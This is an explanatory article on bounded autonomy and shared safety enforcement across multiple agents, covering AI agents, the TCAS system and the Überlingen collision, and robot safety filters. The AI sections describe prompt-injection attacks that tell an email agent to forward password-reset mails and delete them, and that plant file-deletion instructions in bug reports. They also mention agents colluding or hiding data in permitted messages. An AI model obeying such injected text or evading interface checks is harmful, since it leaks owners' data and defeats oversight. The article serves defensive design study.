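# Bounded autonomy in multi-agent systems: how safety enforcement is shared among several agents

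## What bounded autonomy means and why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Bounded autonomy is freedom to act within set limits on information, computation, authority or available actions. An *agent* may be a program, a robot or a vehicle, as long as it chooses and carries out actions with some independence. The term "bounded autonomy" has spread through business software along with language-model agents, programs that use a model such as Claude or GPT to decide what to do next. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) cites several companies that have adopted it, including the database firm MongoDB, which recommends that agents move up through "graduated authority levels" and leave a lasting audit trail. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a review whose cases include power systems and high-performance computing, concludes that the most credible deployments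 in every field have bounded rather than full autonomy.

Limits are simple to state for one agent but harder for several agents acting on the same environment, because each can stay within its own limits while the group causes harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists coordination failures, feedback loops and cascades that can arise without any faulty agent or outside attacker. It advises organisations that deploy agents to test how the agents behave together, even if each has already passed a safety evaluation.

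### Agents, enforcers and rules

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a hypothetical Email-Bot that reads new messages, searches the old inbox for context and sends replies on its owner's behalf. Suppose the owner wants it to write only to addresses in the address book, and installs a program that blocks all other messages. That program is an *enforcer*, a component that can block, change or delay an agent's action to uphold a rule. The address-book rule is a *local rule* because the enforcer can check it using only the outgoing message and the address book.

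The owner adds a second agent, which keeps a public calendar and has a local rule never to open the inbox. The Email-Bot may send it dates, and its address is in the book. When a letter arrives from a hospital, the Email-Bot passes on "Thursday, 10:00, oncology clinic", and the calendar agent publishes the entry. Both agents kept their local rules, but the owner wanted a *global rule*, a rule about the whole system: nothing in private mail reaches strangers. Neither enforcer could check this rule, because the Email-Bot's enforcer couldn't see the calendar and the calendar agent's enforcer had no record of where the entry came from.

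That missing record is the entry's *provenance*, the list of sources behind a piece of information. The example also includes a *delegation*, because the Email-Bot passed another agent a task and some authority to act. Other global rules concern a single moment. For example, whether two robots collide depends on their *joint action*, the combination of actions that all agents take at the same time, and cannot be determined from one robot's position alone.

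One kind of enforcer, a *sidecar*, is a small program that runs beside an agent and intercepts its messages and tool calls (requests to other software, such as a database or a mail server). Another kind, a *shield*, removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, and engineers compute it from a formal rule.

### Four kinds of bound

*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, June 2026) argues that developers should treat limits on agents as something to design, though most have treated them as obstacles to overcome. It names four kinds of limit, the last of which it calls "affordances", meaning the actions open to an agent.

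| Bound | What it limits | An Email-Bot with this bound |
|---|---|---|
| Information | What the agent can observe or remember | Reads this week's mail but not the archive |
| Computation | How much it can calculate or plan | Stops after twenty reasoning steps per message |
| Authority | What it may do without consent | Drafts replies that the owner must approve |
| Available actions | What it can do at all | Has no function for deleting mail |

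Limiting an agent's authority requires an enforcer, but limiting its available actions does not. If an Email-Bot has a delete function but no permission to use it, an enforcer has to check the permission. Removing the function makes that check unnecessary.

Bounds can be hard, like a permission system or a fixed budget, or soft, like a penalty during training for large side effects. Their effect also depends on the goal, and a bound protects against a harm only if it limits something the harm requires. Hyland and colleagues compare two chess programs, one that looks up stored positions and one that searches ahead with a chess engine. More computing time improves the second but not the first, which is limited by memory, so cutting the first program's computing time would not restrict it.

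Bounds also make agents less likely to complete their tasks. *L3M* (2026) presents software for running language-model agents under limits that only narrow as tasks are passed down, and measures this effect on 37 command-line tasks. The agent's success rate within three attempts was 41.7% with an ordinary command shell and 27.0% with only tools whose effects were reversible or strictly limited.

### Dividing dangerous abilities among agents

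Many harms require several abilities at once. The main proposal of Hyland and colleagues is therefore to give those abilities to different agents and to control every interface where the abilities could recombine. Their clearest example is a combination that Willison (2025) described a year earlier in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally.

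The danger arises because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the web page or email under review as one sequence of text, and cannot reliably tell which words carry the owner's authority. An attacker can therefore use *prompt injection*, for example by sending the Email-Bot a message with instructions to forward all password-reset emails to a certain address and then delete them. Stealing data this way requires untrusted content that contains the instruction, access to private data, and an outward channel for sending the data. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such thefts, and notes that vendors mostly fixed them by closing the outward channel.

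Meta turned the observation into a rule for single agents. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it changes things or communicates externally. An agent that needs all three must work under supervision, for instance by a person who approves its actions. The Email-Bot could comply by reading mail only from trusted senders, or by holding each message to a stranger until its owner has reviewed the draft.

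Hyland and colleagues divide the three abilities among separate agents. One agent reads the private data and produces summaries under strict terms. A second handles web pages inside a sandbox, an environment from which it cannot reach anything else. A third sends messages and receives only approved content. A verifier checks each transfer. An instruction injected into a web page therefore reaches an agent that has no private data and cannot send messages. To do damage, the instruction must cross an interface, where software can log, filter, slow down or block it.

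Each of these agents would pass Meta's Rule of Two if checked separately, yet the system as a whole has all three properties. The safety of the divided design depends on the interfaces. Hyland and colleagues accept this, and they call a narrow verifier with an unrestricted communication channel unsafe.

Hyland and colleagues wrote a position paper, with arguments and a research agenda but no experiment, and they openly discuss objections. An agent may hide forbidden information inside a permitted message. Agents may collude, more easily if they share training data. Some agent has to assign the tasks, and if it has access to everything, it recreates the single all-powerful system one level up. Some abilities, such as planning and persuasion, serve both useful and harmful ends, so dividing abilities among agents can't separate the good uses from the bad. Hyland and colleagues reply to this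 last objection that one can still separate planning from execution, and proposal from approval.

Their diagrams show safety as a threshold on each ability, so an agent is safe while it stays below every threshold. In an appendix, they also concede that a combination of different but limited resources may be enough for harm. In such cases, keeping every agent below every threshold is not enough to keep the group safe.

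### Why local promises need not add up

Let agents 1 to n keep the promises P₁ to Pₙ, and let G be the global property that the owner wants. Hyland and colleagues write the difficulty in one line:

P₁ ∧ … ∧ Pₙ ⇏ G

The agents' promises, even taken together, may not imply G. Suppose two purchasing agents share an account that holds $100, and G is that the account never goes below zero. If each agent promises to spend no more than $100, both can keep their promises and still overdraw the account by $100. If each promises to spend no more than $50, the promises do imply G, but neither agent can make a $70 purchase even when the other buys nothing. To allow that purchase safely, either the other agent must first commit to spending no more than $30, or one enforcer must watch the account itself.

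A *contract* is a set of promises, one per agent, that the other agents' enforcers may rely on. According to *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a contract can certify safety only when the local obligations together entail the global objective, which must be proved separately. Confirming that each purchasing agent stays under $100 does not show whether their combined spending will cause an overdraft. The same problem can arise when two actions are dangerous only together, or when the pieces of a secret are held in different departments.

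Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, reach a similar position from the engineering of dependable systems. They observe that as more components contain AI, attention tends to shift from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and they argue that assurance requires the opposite. Hyland and colleagues are more hopeful about checking components, but they too say that without theorems on when local guarantees still hold after components are combined, modular design is a rule of thumb that guarantees nothing.

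### The smallest counterexample

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that safe parts can make an unsafe whole even when there are very few of them. Spera models a system as a set of capabilities and a set of rules by which some capabilities produce others. A rule fires only when all its preconditions are present. The *closure* of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything you get by firing rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

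The counterexample has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and one rule, {u₁, u₂} → f. Only f is forbidden. For example, u₁ could be reading the payroll file, u₂ sending mail outside the company, and f sending salary data outside the company. Agent A holds u₁ and agent B holds u₂.

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}. The rule lacks u₂ and does not fire, so A is safe.
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}. The rule lacks u₁, so B is safe.
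- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}. The rule fires, and the pair is unsafe.

Two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their union is unsafe. The smallest possible example involves two capabilities that are harmless separately and a forbidden third that becomes possible when they are combined.

A check of single links misses this. Such a check uses a graph in which an arrow from one capability to another means that the first alone is enough to obtain the second. An arrow from u₁ to f would be false, since payroll access alone doesn't let an agent send anything, and so would an arrow from u₂ to f. Without these arrows, the graph has no route to f, even from the pair, because every route must start with a step from a single capability. An auditor who follows the links therefore finds nothing wrong with A, B, or the two together. Adding the false arrows would make the audit flag every agent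 that can read the payroll, including one with no contact with the outside world. A graph can represent the case with an artificial extra node for "u₁ and u₂", as Spera acknowledges, but that node encodes the same two-part rule.

*Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) shows that the framework is equivalent to propositional Datalog, a simple language of if-then rules. In Datalog, the counterexample is a single rule, "f if u₁ and u₂", and any system with rules of that form is open to the same failure. As Spera acknowledges, the mathematics is not new. Logicians have known the pattern since the 1970s, and security engineers have long dealt with intruders who combine small privileges into a large one.

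Spera adds an application to AI agents and a measurement of how often such rules occur. Of 900 recorded runs from two public collections of multi-tool tasks, 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several earlier results together. Most such steps are presumably harmless. In Spera's example, a travel agent needs both a price and a visa check before it books a flight. The figure shows that the structure is common but doesn't measure how often it leads to harm. An automatic procedure inferred the dependencies in the larger collection, and people checked only a tenth of the sample.

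### What a controlled interface can still prevent

The theorem shows that some unions of safe sets are unsafe, but many others are safe. It also assumes that joining agents A and B pools everything they have, so every rule can draw on both. Real agents have only the contact that their designers give them. In Spera's notation, the payroll rule could include a third precondition, c, for a channel that carries salary data from A to B: {u₁, u₂, c} → f. Without c, the company can keep both agents and f remains unreachable. Spera writes that better component design cannot repair the failure, which may be so, but a better interface between the agents can.

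Spera also gives a joint check that works, which starts with compiling a list of minimal unsafe sets. Each set is a combination of capabilities that leads to a forbidden capability, but would not if any one member were removed. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include every member of a set on the list. In the payroll case, the list has one entry, {u₁, u₂}. Compiling the list can be very slow for a large system, but it only has to be done once, and each later check is quick. The check also requires someone to know every agent's capabilities and every rule that combines them, which may be harder in practice.

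How much can a controlled channel hold back? *L3M* works out one case. A private agent can read a project's source code but has no network access. A researcher agent can search the web but has no access to the project, and the two communicate only by mail. Let S be the source code, M everything the private agent mails, E everything the researcher sends out, and Z the public information. If M is the only path from S to E, and M always has a fixed length of k bytes, then

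I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ 8k bits.

I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and H measures how much information a message can contain. The first step holds because the researcher cannot reveal more about the source than it learned from the mail. The last step holds because k bytes are 8k bits. A 100-byte mail therefore limits the leak to 800 bits, however many pages the researcher visits.

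The bound holds only under strict conditions. The length of the mail carries information if it varies, and so do the timing and number of letters and any file that both agents can see. L3M does not yet enforce such a budget. Even a leak within the budget could be serious, because 800 bits is a tiny part of a code base but ample room for a password.

Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, tested a narrow channel in the opposite direction, to keep hostile instructions out. In each of 232 software bug reports, they hid an instruction to delete a file or write a secret code into a new one. A single unprotected agent running on GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of the bugs and carried out 97.0% of the attacks. The researchers then split the work between an agent that reads the report and an agent that edits the code. With no communication from reader to editor, the pair carried out no attacks but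 also fixed no bugs, because the editor received no description of the problem. When the reader could pass hints of at most 100 characters, each screened by a detector, the pair fixed 62.5% of the bugs and again carried out none of the attacks.

Attackers who knew the design and wrote short hints to suit it succeeded in 11 of the 232 attacks, or 4.7%. The defence relies on the observation that current models rarely fall for very short injections, and Hu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. Still, the comparison isolates the channel's effect fairly well. Removing the channel entirely made the system useless, though it was as secure against the ordinary attacks as the version with the narrow channel.

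### Three ways shared enforcement fails

When several enforcers share the work of upholding a global rule, the arrangement can fail through a gap, a conflict or needless restriction.

- **Gap:** No enforcer covers the harmful action or combination of actions, as when the hospital appointment reached the public calendar.
- **Conflict:** Two enforcers make demands that no joint action can satisfy, so the agents stall or one enforcer has to give way.
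- **Needless restriction:** The enforcers block work that would have been safe, such as the $70 purchase on a day when the other agent spends nothing.

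## Aircraft that agree on how to avoid each other: TCAS and the Überlingen collision

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision. TCAS II, the version on large airliners, also tells them whether to climb or descend. Each aircraft has its own TCAS computer, and when two computers detect the same danger, they exchange short radio messages so that they give their crews opposite instructions. This coordination supports a global rule, that no two aircraft collide, without a central computer monitoring them all.

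Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft far enough apart that TCAS is not needed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains in its booklet *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011) that airlines and authorities wanted a last resort for when controllers fail. Their search began after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Early designs were impractical, partly because two aircraft need a very reliable radio link to coordinate opposite manoeuvres. After another collision, over Cerritos in California in 1986, Congress made TCAS II compulsory for larger passenger aircraft, with a final deadline at the end of 1993. European states required it from 2000.

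### From the first signal to an instruction to climb

TCAS relies on the transponder, a radio device that aircraft already carry to answer ground radar. It interrogates each nearby transponder every five seconds at long range and every second at closer range. It calculates the other aircraft's distance from the delay before the reply, finds its bearing with a directional antenna, and reads its altitude from the reply. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft that has no working transponder, and a wrong altitude report leads to a wrong calculation.

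From successive replies, the computer works out how fast the two aircraft are closing and estimates the time left until they are nearest to each other. Engineers call this time *tau*:

tau (seconds) = 3600 × distance (nautical miles) ÷ closing speed (knots)

Two aircraft that are 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots are 50 seconds from meeting. The computer also calculates the time until both aircraft reach the same altitude, and it normally raises an alarm only when both times fall below a threshold. If the aircraft approach each other very slowly, these times would give no warning until they were very close, so the computer also uses fixed limits on distance and difference in height.

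| Aircraft's altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 feet above ground | 20 seconds | None |
| 1,000 to 2,350 feet above ground | 25 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 2,350 to 5,000 feet | 30 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 5,000 to 10,000 feet | 40 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 10,000 to 20,000 feet | 45 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Above 20,000 feet | 48 seconds | 35 seconds |

A *traffic advisory* is a warning. A voice in the cockpit calls "traffic, traffic", and the crew looks for the other aircraft and prepares to act, but international rules forbid manoeuvring on this warning alone. A *resolution advisory* is an instruction about vertical movement only, such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend". The computer assumes that the pilot will respond within five seconds and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute.

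To choose a direction, the computer projects the other aircraft's path to the point of closest approach and compares two paths for its own aircraft, one climbing and one descending. It picks the path with more vertical separation, unless that path crosses the other aircraft's altitude and the opposite direction would still give enough separation (600 feet at normal cruising altitudes). It then selects the mildest manoeuvre that provides enough separation.

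TCAS II issues advisories but doesn't move the controls. An advisory has no effect until a pilot carries it out, so the computer and the crew together make up the enforcer.

### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

Two computers that made this calculation separately could both decide to climb. To prevent this, a computer that has chosen a direction sends the other aircraft a message every second for as long as the advisory lasts, restricting which way it can manoeuvre. For example, if the first aircraft is going to climb, the message limits the second to downward manoeuvres.

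Before choosing a direction, each computer checks whether the other aircraft has already sent its choice, and if so, it takes the opposite direction. One aircraft usually detects the danger slightly earlier, so it chooses first and the other responds.

Occasionally both computers detect the danger at once, and each chooses a direction before receiving the other's message. If they choose the same direction, the aircraft with the higher *Mode S address*, a number that identifies its transponder, reverses its choice. Because the two addresses differ, exactly one aircraft reverses, and the computers don't need to negotiate further.

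The two aircraft's computers coordinate a single choice, which aircraft will climb and which will descend. Each computer has the other aircraft's distance, bearing, altitude and choice to climb or descend, but no information about what a controller has told either crew or whether the other crew intends to comply.

The FAA cites safety studies which estimated that TCAS would cut near mid-air collisions to less than a tenth of the number expected without it, though it would also cause a few. These results depend on pilots responding as modelled in the TCAS software and on the other aircraft not manoeuvring in a way that defeats the advisory.

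### The collision of 1 July 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying north from Bergamo to Brussels. A Tupolev Tu-154M with 69 people aboard was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona. Both were at 36,000 feet, and their paths crossed at a right angle near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. The Swiss control centre in Zurich was responsible for both.

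Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute from flight recorders, cockpit recordings and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) gives these times, in UTC:

| Time | Boeing | Tupolev | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | – |
| 21:34:49 | – | – | Begins telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
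| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "descend, descend" | TCAS: "climb, climb", as the pilot starts to descend | Finishes the instruction |
| 21:35:03 | Descends | Descends | Repeats the instruction |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS: "increase descent" | Descends | – |
| 21:35:19 | Reports "TCAS descent" by radio | Descends | Does not hear the report |
| 21:35:24 | Descends | TCAS: "increase climb" | – |
| 21:35:32 | Collides at 34,890 feet | Collides at 34,890 feet | – |

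All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died.

The TCAS computers had worked as designed. When they issued the resolution advisories, the aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 718 knots, which gives a tau of about 36 seconds. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so its advisory was to descend and the Tupolev's was to climb. If both computers had chosen the same direction, the Boeing's would have had to reverse its advisory, because the Boeing's address (894012 in hexadecimal) was higher than the Tupolev's (154F38).

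The Tupolev's crew received the TCAS advisory just as the controller finished speaking. A copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out that the advisory was to climb. The instructor in command answered, "He is guiding us down", and the discussion ended when the controller called again. The Boeing's captain followed his own aircraft's advisory and began to descend within two seconds.

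Simulations by specialists at EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first TCAS advisories. The controller's plan would probably have worked too if the Boeing had stayed level at 36,000 feet, because the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time their paths crossed and would have passed below it. The aircraft collided because the Boeing followed the TCAS plan while the Tupolev followed the controller's, so both descended.

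The agreement between the two TCAS units then made matters worse. The Boeing's unit still relied on the Tupolev climbing, which it was not doing. When the danger persisted, the unit instructed the Boeing's crew to "increase descent". They complied, and the difference in altitude between the aircraft shrank.

### What the controller could not see

The controller had no display of TCAS advisories. The equipment could send them to the ground automatically, but nobody had activated the link, so he could learn of an advisory only if a crew reported it by radio. The Tupolev's crew did not report theirs. The Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after receiving it, because the captain was flying alone while the copilot returned from the lavatory, and other calls were occupying the frequency. Both pilots then started speaking at once, and the rest of their message overlapped with a call from an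 Airbus on a different frequency.

Radar did not show the controller the Boeing's descent in time. His screen refreshed every 12 seconds, and at 21:35:12 it showed the Boeing only 100 feet below its assigned level, which was within tolerance. The descent became visible at 21:35:24, eight seconds before the collision. By then the controller had seen the Tupolev descend, considered the conflict solved, and turned to a neighbouring workstation to guide the Airbus towards Friedrichshafen.

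Several other safeguards were missing that night:

- **Visual alert:** Maintenance work had disabled a warning on the controller's screen that would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. He did not realise that it was off.
- **Telephone:** Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger at 21:33:24 and tried eleven times to call Zurich, but technicians had disconnected the direct lines.
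- **Second controller:** A colleague was resting in a lounge, under an informal arrangement that the company's management had tolerated for years.

The controller needed to order the descent by 21:33:49, one minute earlier than he did, to keep the aircraft the required distance apart.

The Boeing's crew could in principle have heard him, because both aircraft were on the same frequency, but the copilot was not yet wearing his headset. Their operations manual also prohibited them from ever manoeuvring against an advisory.

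### Two authorities without a clear order of precedence

The TCAS protocol determines which aircraft climbs and which descends, provided that both crews obey. It can't resolve a conflict with a controller's instruction, because its coordination messages restrict the other aircraft's TCAS computer but don't reach the controller. People needed a rule about which instruction to follow, and the rules in force in 2002 were unclear on this.

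The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, warned against manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS advisory, in an annex made up mainly of technical specifications. ICAO's operating procedures for pilots described TCAS as an aid and left pilots "their best judgement and full authority". The procedures did not cover what to do when an advisory and a contrary instruction from a controller arrived together. Controllers were not to interfere with a TCAS manoeuvre once a pilot had reported it, so this protection depended on the pilot's radio call reaching the controller.

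The Tupolev's flight manual described visual lookout and the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional instrument, but elsewhere it prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS advisory. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, yet told pilots to follow an advisory that conflicted with a controller's clearance. A leaflet from Europe's joint aviation authorities clearly gave TCAS priority, but it had no legal force for either airline. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, which covered the report, noted that regulators and manufacturers had interpreted ICAO's ambiguous rules differently.

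The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew manoeuvred against their TCAS advisory. It listed the contradictory rules and the staffing in Zurich among the deeper causes. It also believed the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

A similar failure had nearly caused a collision over Japan in 2001. According to the FAA, pilots there also manoeuvred in the opposite direction to the displayed advisory.

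### Giving the onboard advisory precedence

In October 2002, three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if they received a contrary instruction before, during or after it. Pilots could disregard the advisory only if following it would be too dangerous. ICAO has since given advisories priority over contrary instructions in its procedures for pilots.

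There are good reasons to follow TCAS rather than the controller in the last half-minute. A resolution advisory appears only when ordinary separation has broken down, and TCAS has already coordinated with the other aircraft. TCAS also updates its data every second, whereas the radar picture in Zurich could be 12 seconds old. The BFU accepted that pilots should in principle have the final decision, but argued that they have no better basis for it than TCAS provides. Consulting the controller first could use up the time left for the manoeuvre.

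In the Tupolev's manual, a warning that the aircraft was about to hit the ground took priority over a TCAS advisory. Software agents with incompatible rules need a similar order of priority.

Even when pilots know to follow TCAS over the controller, the controller may not know that an advisory has been issued and may go on giving instructions that the pilot must ignore. In 2004 the BFU therefore also recommended that ICAO develop automatic transmission of advisories to the ground. According to the FAA, TCAS has been able since Version 7.0 to broadcast an advisory when it first appears and every eight seconds afterwards. Controllers benefit only if their centre receives and displays these broadcasts.

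### When the other aircraft breaks the agreement

Precedence also depends on pilots following the rule, so engineers changed the software to protect a crew that complies when the other does not. The version aboard both aircraft at Überlingen could already reverse an advisory from "descend" to "climb", but only under strict conditions meant to prevent frequent reversals. One condition required the aircraft to be more than 100 feet apart in altitude in the new direction. The Boeing and the Tupolev were less than 100 feet apart in altitude as they descended, and the software did not reverse the advisory.

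Engineers had developed a modification for such cases before the accident. EUROCONTROL's analysis found that, with this modification, TCAS would have issued a climb advisory to the Boeing's crew, and the aircraft would have missed each other if the crew had followed it. Version 7.1, whose standard appeared in June 2008, added new reversal logic for two aircraft that climb or descend together because one of them is ignoring its advisory. TCAS on the other aircraft can then reverse its own advisory, even though the two systems had agreed on directions.

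The same version replaced the instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". Pilots had occasionally responded to the old instruction by climbing or descending faster, when the correct response was always to climb or descend more slowly.

### ACAS X, the successor

ICAO's general name for such equipment is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS), and ACAS X is the designated successor to TCAS. The designers of ACAS X replaced much of the hand-written logic with tables that a computer calculates in advance from a probabilistic model of how encounters develop. In a review of the field, Katz (2025) counts both TCAS and ACAS X among the solutions that regulators have validated and accepted.

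ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* added two of the ACAS X variants to the international standard from 3 November 2022. ACAS Xa is for large commercial aircraft, and ACAS Xo adds modes that prevent unwanted alerts in special operations such as approaches to parallel runways. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* lets operators of larger turbine-powered aeroplanes choose between TCAS II Version 7.1 and ACAS Xa. Aircraft with different systems will therefore meet in the same airspace and must still manoeuvre in opposite directions.

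The transition to ACAS X became more urgent in the United States after an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Washington on 29 January 2025, killing 67 people. They collided at about 300 feet, far below the altitude at which TCAS II begins to issue resolution advisories. *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (ALPA, 2026), from the pilots' union, reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended moving both new and existing aircraft to ACAS X. The NTSB also wants helicopters near the busiest airports to carry a variant called ACAS Xr, but in 2026 it still had to ask the standards body to finish and publish the specification. *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (Homendy, 2026), issued in July, says that all 50 of the investigation's recommendations must be carried out to prevent another such collision.

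## Robots that each keep their own safety filter

A safety filter is an onboard enforcer that checks each of a robot's movement commands and changes any that could cause a collision. Unlike TCAS, which only advises a pilot, the filter acts directly on the motors. Engineers can give every robot its own filter, which works from what that robot senses nearby, without a central computer. The global rule that no two robots collide applies to pairs of robots, but each filter controls only one robot.

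### A trusted controller behind an untrusted one

The *Simplex architecture* is a general design for running a program that nobody has proved safe. Lui Sha and colleagues devised it for a machine with a single controller, and Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended it to groups. Simplex has three parts:

- **Advanced controller:** This program does the useful work, such as steering to a destination. It may be too complex for anyone to prove it safe.
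- **Baseline controller:** This program only keeps the machine out of danger, and engineers have proved that it does.
- **Decision module:** This switching rule hands control to the baseline controller when the advanced controller's next action could lead to danger.

The decision module must switch to the baseline controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe. A robot driving at full speed towards a wall one centimetre away has not yet hit anything, but no controller can stop it in time. Simplex therefore distinguishes *admissible* states, in which the machine is breaking no rule, from *recoverable* states, from which the baseline controller can keep it within the rules indefinitely. If the decision module always switches while the machine is in a recoverable state, even a very bad advanced controller can't make the machine unsafe.

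This guarantee depends on the proof for the baseline controller, so engineers can use only programs that have such a proof. *The black-box simplex architecture for runtime assurance of multi-agent CPS* presents a later variant that replaces the advance proof with checks while the system is running.

### Two robots on a collision course

Suppose two robots drive straight towards each other. Each can brake at 1 m/s², and they are 4 metres further apart than the minimum distance they must keep. Their combined stopping distance is v² ÷ 2a, where v is their closing speed and a is their combined braking. The closing speed a filter can allow depends on what its designers assumed about the other robot.

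| Assumption in both filters | Braking relied on | Highest closing speed allowed | What happens at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both robots will brake | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s | Both brake and stop exactly at the minimum distance |
| The other robot will not brake | 1 m/s² | About 2.8 m/s | Both brake and stop with 2 m to spare |
| The other robot will do all the braking | 1 m/s² | About 2.8 m/s | Neither brakes, and they collide |

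Two robots stop early if each robot's filter relies only on its own brakes, but they crash if each filter relies only on the other robot's brakes, even though the filters calculate the same speed limit in both cases. The filters therefore also need a contract that sets how hard each robot will brake.

Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, give the general formula for two robots i and j. Let αᵢ and αⱼ be the hardest braking that each can manage, d the distance between them and Dₛ the minimum distance. The pair is safe as long as

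closing speed ≤ √(2(αᵢ + αⱼ)(d − Dₛ)).

Only movement along the line between the robots counts as closing speed, so two robots that drive side by side at the same speed face no restriction.

### Barrier functions

The formula can be turned into a safety margin, h, by subtracting the actual closing speed from the highest safe one:

h = √(2(αᵢ + αⱼ)(d − Dₛ)) − closing speed.

This h is an example of a *control barrier function*, a number calculated from the robots' positions and speeds that is zero or more when they are safe and negative when they are not. To keep h from falling below zero, Wang and colleagues limit how fast it may fall:

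rate of change of h ≥ −γh³.

When the safety margin h is wide, it may shrink quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of decrease also approaches zero, so the margin never runs out. The constant γ (gamma) determines how quickly a robot may approach the limit.

With γ set to 1, the two robots in the example need no braking at a closing speed of 2 m/s. At 3 m/s, h is 1 and the condition requires 0.5 m/s² of braking from the pair. At 4 m/s, h is zero and they must brake at the full 2 m/s².

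Wang and colleagues' filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the one the robot's ordinary controller proposed. A proposal that is already safe passes through unchanged. The filter does not switch to a separate baseline controller.

### Who does how much of the braking

The barrier condition sets the total braking required of a pair of robots. A central computer could choose both robots' commands together, but it would need more computation and communication as the group grows. Wang and colleagues therefore split the braking between the robots in proportion to their braking ability, α. In a head-on approach, robot i supplies the fraction αᵢ ÷ (αᵢ + αⱼ) of the required braking and robot j supplies the rest.

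They tested this on three small Khepera III robots, which could brake at 2 m/s², and one larger Magellan Pro, which could brake at only 0.5 m/s². When a Khepera meets the Magellan head-on, the Khepera has to do four fifths of the braking. An equal split would not work because the two must brake at a combined 2.5 m/s² at the speed limit, and the Magellan's half would be 1.25 m/s², more than twice what it can do.

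The four robots had to swap places across a rectangle, using a controller that drove each one straight toward its goal and ignored the others. As they converged, the Kheperas turned aside while the Magellan kept going, and all four reached their goals without colliding. Motion-capture cameras tracked the robots' positions, so the test provides little evidence of how well the filters would work with poorer sensors.

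Wang and colleagues prove that two robots stay safe even if neither knows exactly how well the other can brake, as long as neither robot's filter overestimates the other's braking. Each filter can start from the lowest plausible value and raise its estimate only after observing stronger acceleration. If the estimate is too low, the robots move more slowly than necessary, as in the 2.8 m/s case.

The robots may also use different values of γ, which lets engineers set priorities among them. In a simulation with two robots, the one with the larger γ drove straight to its goal and the other went around it. Wang and colleagues compare this to traffic making way for an ambulance.

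Dividing the duty in advance rules out some safe actions, as the $50 limits on the two purchasing agents do. At 3 m/s, one robot could safely supply all 0.5 m/s² of braking while the other coasted, but the equal division requires 0.25 m/s² from each.

### A copy of Simplex on every robot

In the Distributed Simplex Architecture, published in its final version by Mehmood and colleagues in 2021, every agent has its own advanced controller, baseline controller and decision module. Each agent senses its neighbours' positions and speeds, but the agents don't share their planned actions. When a baseline controller plans its next action, it predicts that the neighbours will neither accelerate nor brake.

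The decision module runs its check at short intervals, every tenth of a second in one case study. It calculates how far each safety margin could fall before the next check if the agents took the worst possible actions. If any margin is smaller than this worst-case fall, the baseline controller takes over. That controller considers only actions that satisfy its half of every pairwise condition and chooses the one that best increases the margins, giving the most weight to the smallest. The advanced controller regains control only when every margin is several times larger than the worst-case fall. Without this higher threshold, control could switch back and forth at every check.

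Each agent's baseline controller takes priority over its advanced controller. No agent's filter takes priority over another's, because the equal split already determines what each must do.

Local safety implies safety for the whole group if these conditions hold:

- Every pair of neighbours starts in a recoverable state.
- Every agent runs the architecture, with the same physical dynamics, baseline controller and switching rule.
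- Every agent knows its neighbours' states accurately.
- Every baseline controller can find an action that satisfies its half of all the pairwise conditions.

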